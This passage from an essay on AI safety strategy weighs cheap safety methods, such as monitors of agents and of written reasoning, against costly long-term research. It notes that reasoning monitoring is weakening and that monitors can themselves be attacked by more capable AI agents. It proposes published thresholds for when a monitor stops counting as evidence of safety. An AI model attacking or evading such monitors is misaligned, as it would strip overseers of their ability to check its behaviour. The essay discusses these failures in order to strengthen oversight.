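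Safety work also has to be ready before anyone needs it. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a hypothetical company to spend most of its safety resources on preparation before AI systems greatly speed up software research. This includes getting ready to obtain safety research from AI and building extreme security. The plan assumes the company is trying to minimise extreme risks, but outsiders can do part of the preparation for a company that isn't. For example, they could test a monitor on open-weight agents now and have it ready when a worried employee gets permission to install one.

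### Whether cheap methods lower the standard

Designing a safety method for a tiny budget may make that budget look acceptable. A company that installs a free monitor can tell regulators that it has addressed misalignment, and legislators may then require only what companies already do. Researchers who get used to asking developers for little may also stop working on what dangerous systems need.

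Reasoning monitoring gives this objection some support. Developers built much of their oversight on a safeguard that took little extra effort because models happened to think in text, and it began to weaken before they had a good replacement. OpenAI now says its results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that within a year the method will very probably be unable to do what companies are asking of it. Defences that take little effort may also fail against more capable attackers. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about safety and usefulness warned that many monitors can themselves be attacked, so better hacking by AI agents could wipe out much of their benefit.

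Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its bumpers approach, which largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. It expects the approach to start failing once systems reason much better than people do, and that stage will require deeper methods. Shah and colleagues think longer-term research bets are worth funding, including the science of how neural networks learn and formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended. Such work can take years, so a company cannot get it quickly once it becomes willing to pay.

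Dropping the cheap methods would be a mistake too, because the next dangerous system may belong to a developer that will use nothing else. Funding both kinds of research makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. Costly methods are useless if no developer becomes willing to pay for them, and cheap methods are useless if AI systems become too capable for them to work. How to divide the money depends on how likely each outcome is, and reasonable people disagree widely about both.

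Developers may use low-cost methods to justify small safety budgets. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing the conditions under which each method stops being enough. For a reasoning monitor, they could set a minimum score on Guan and colleagues' test, below which nobody should cite the monitor as evidence of safety. If a company's next model fell below that score, the company's employees, outside evaluators and regulators would have a specific reason to demand a more expensive method.
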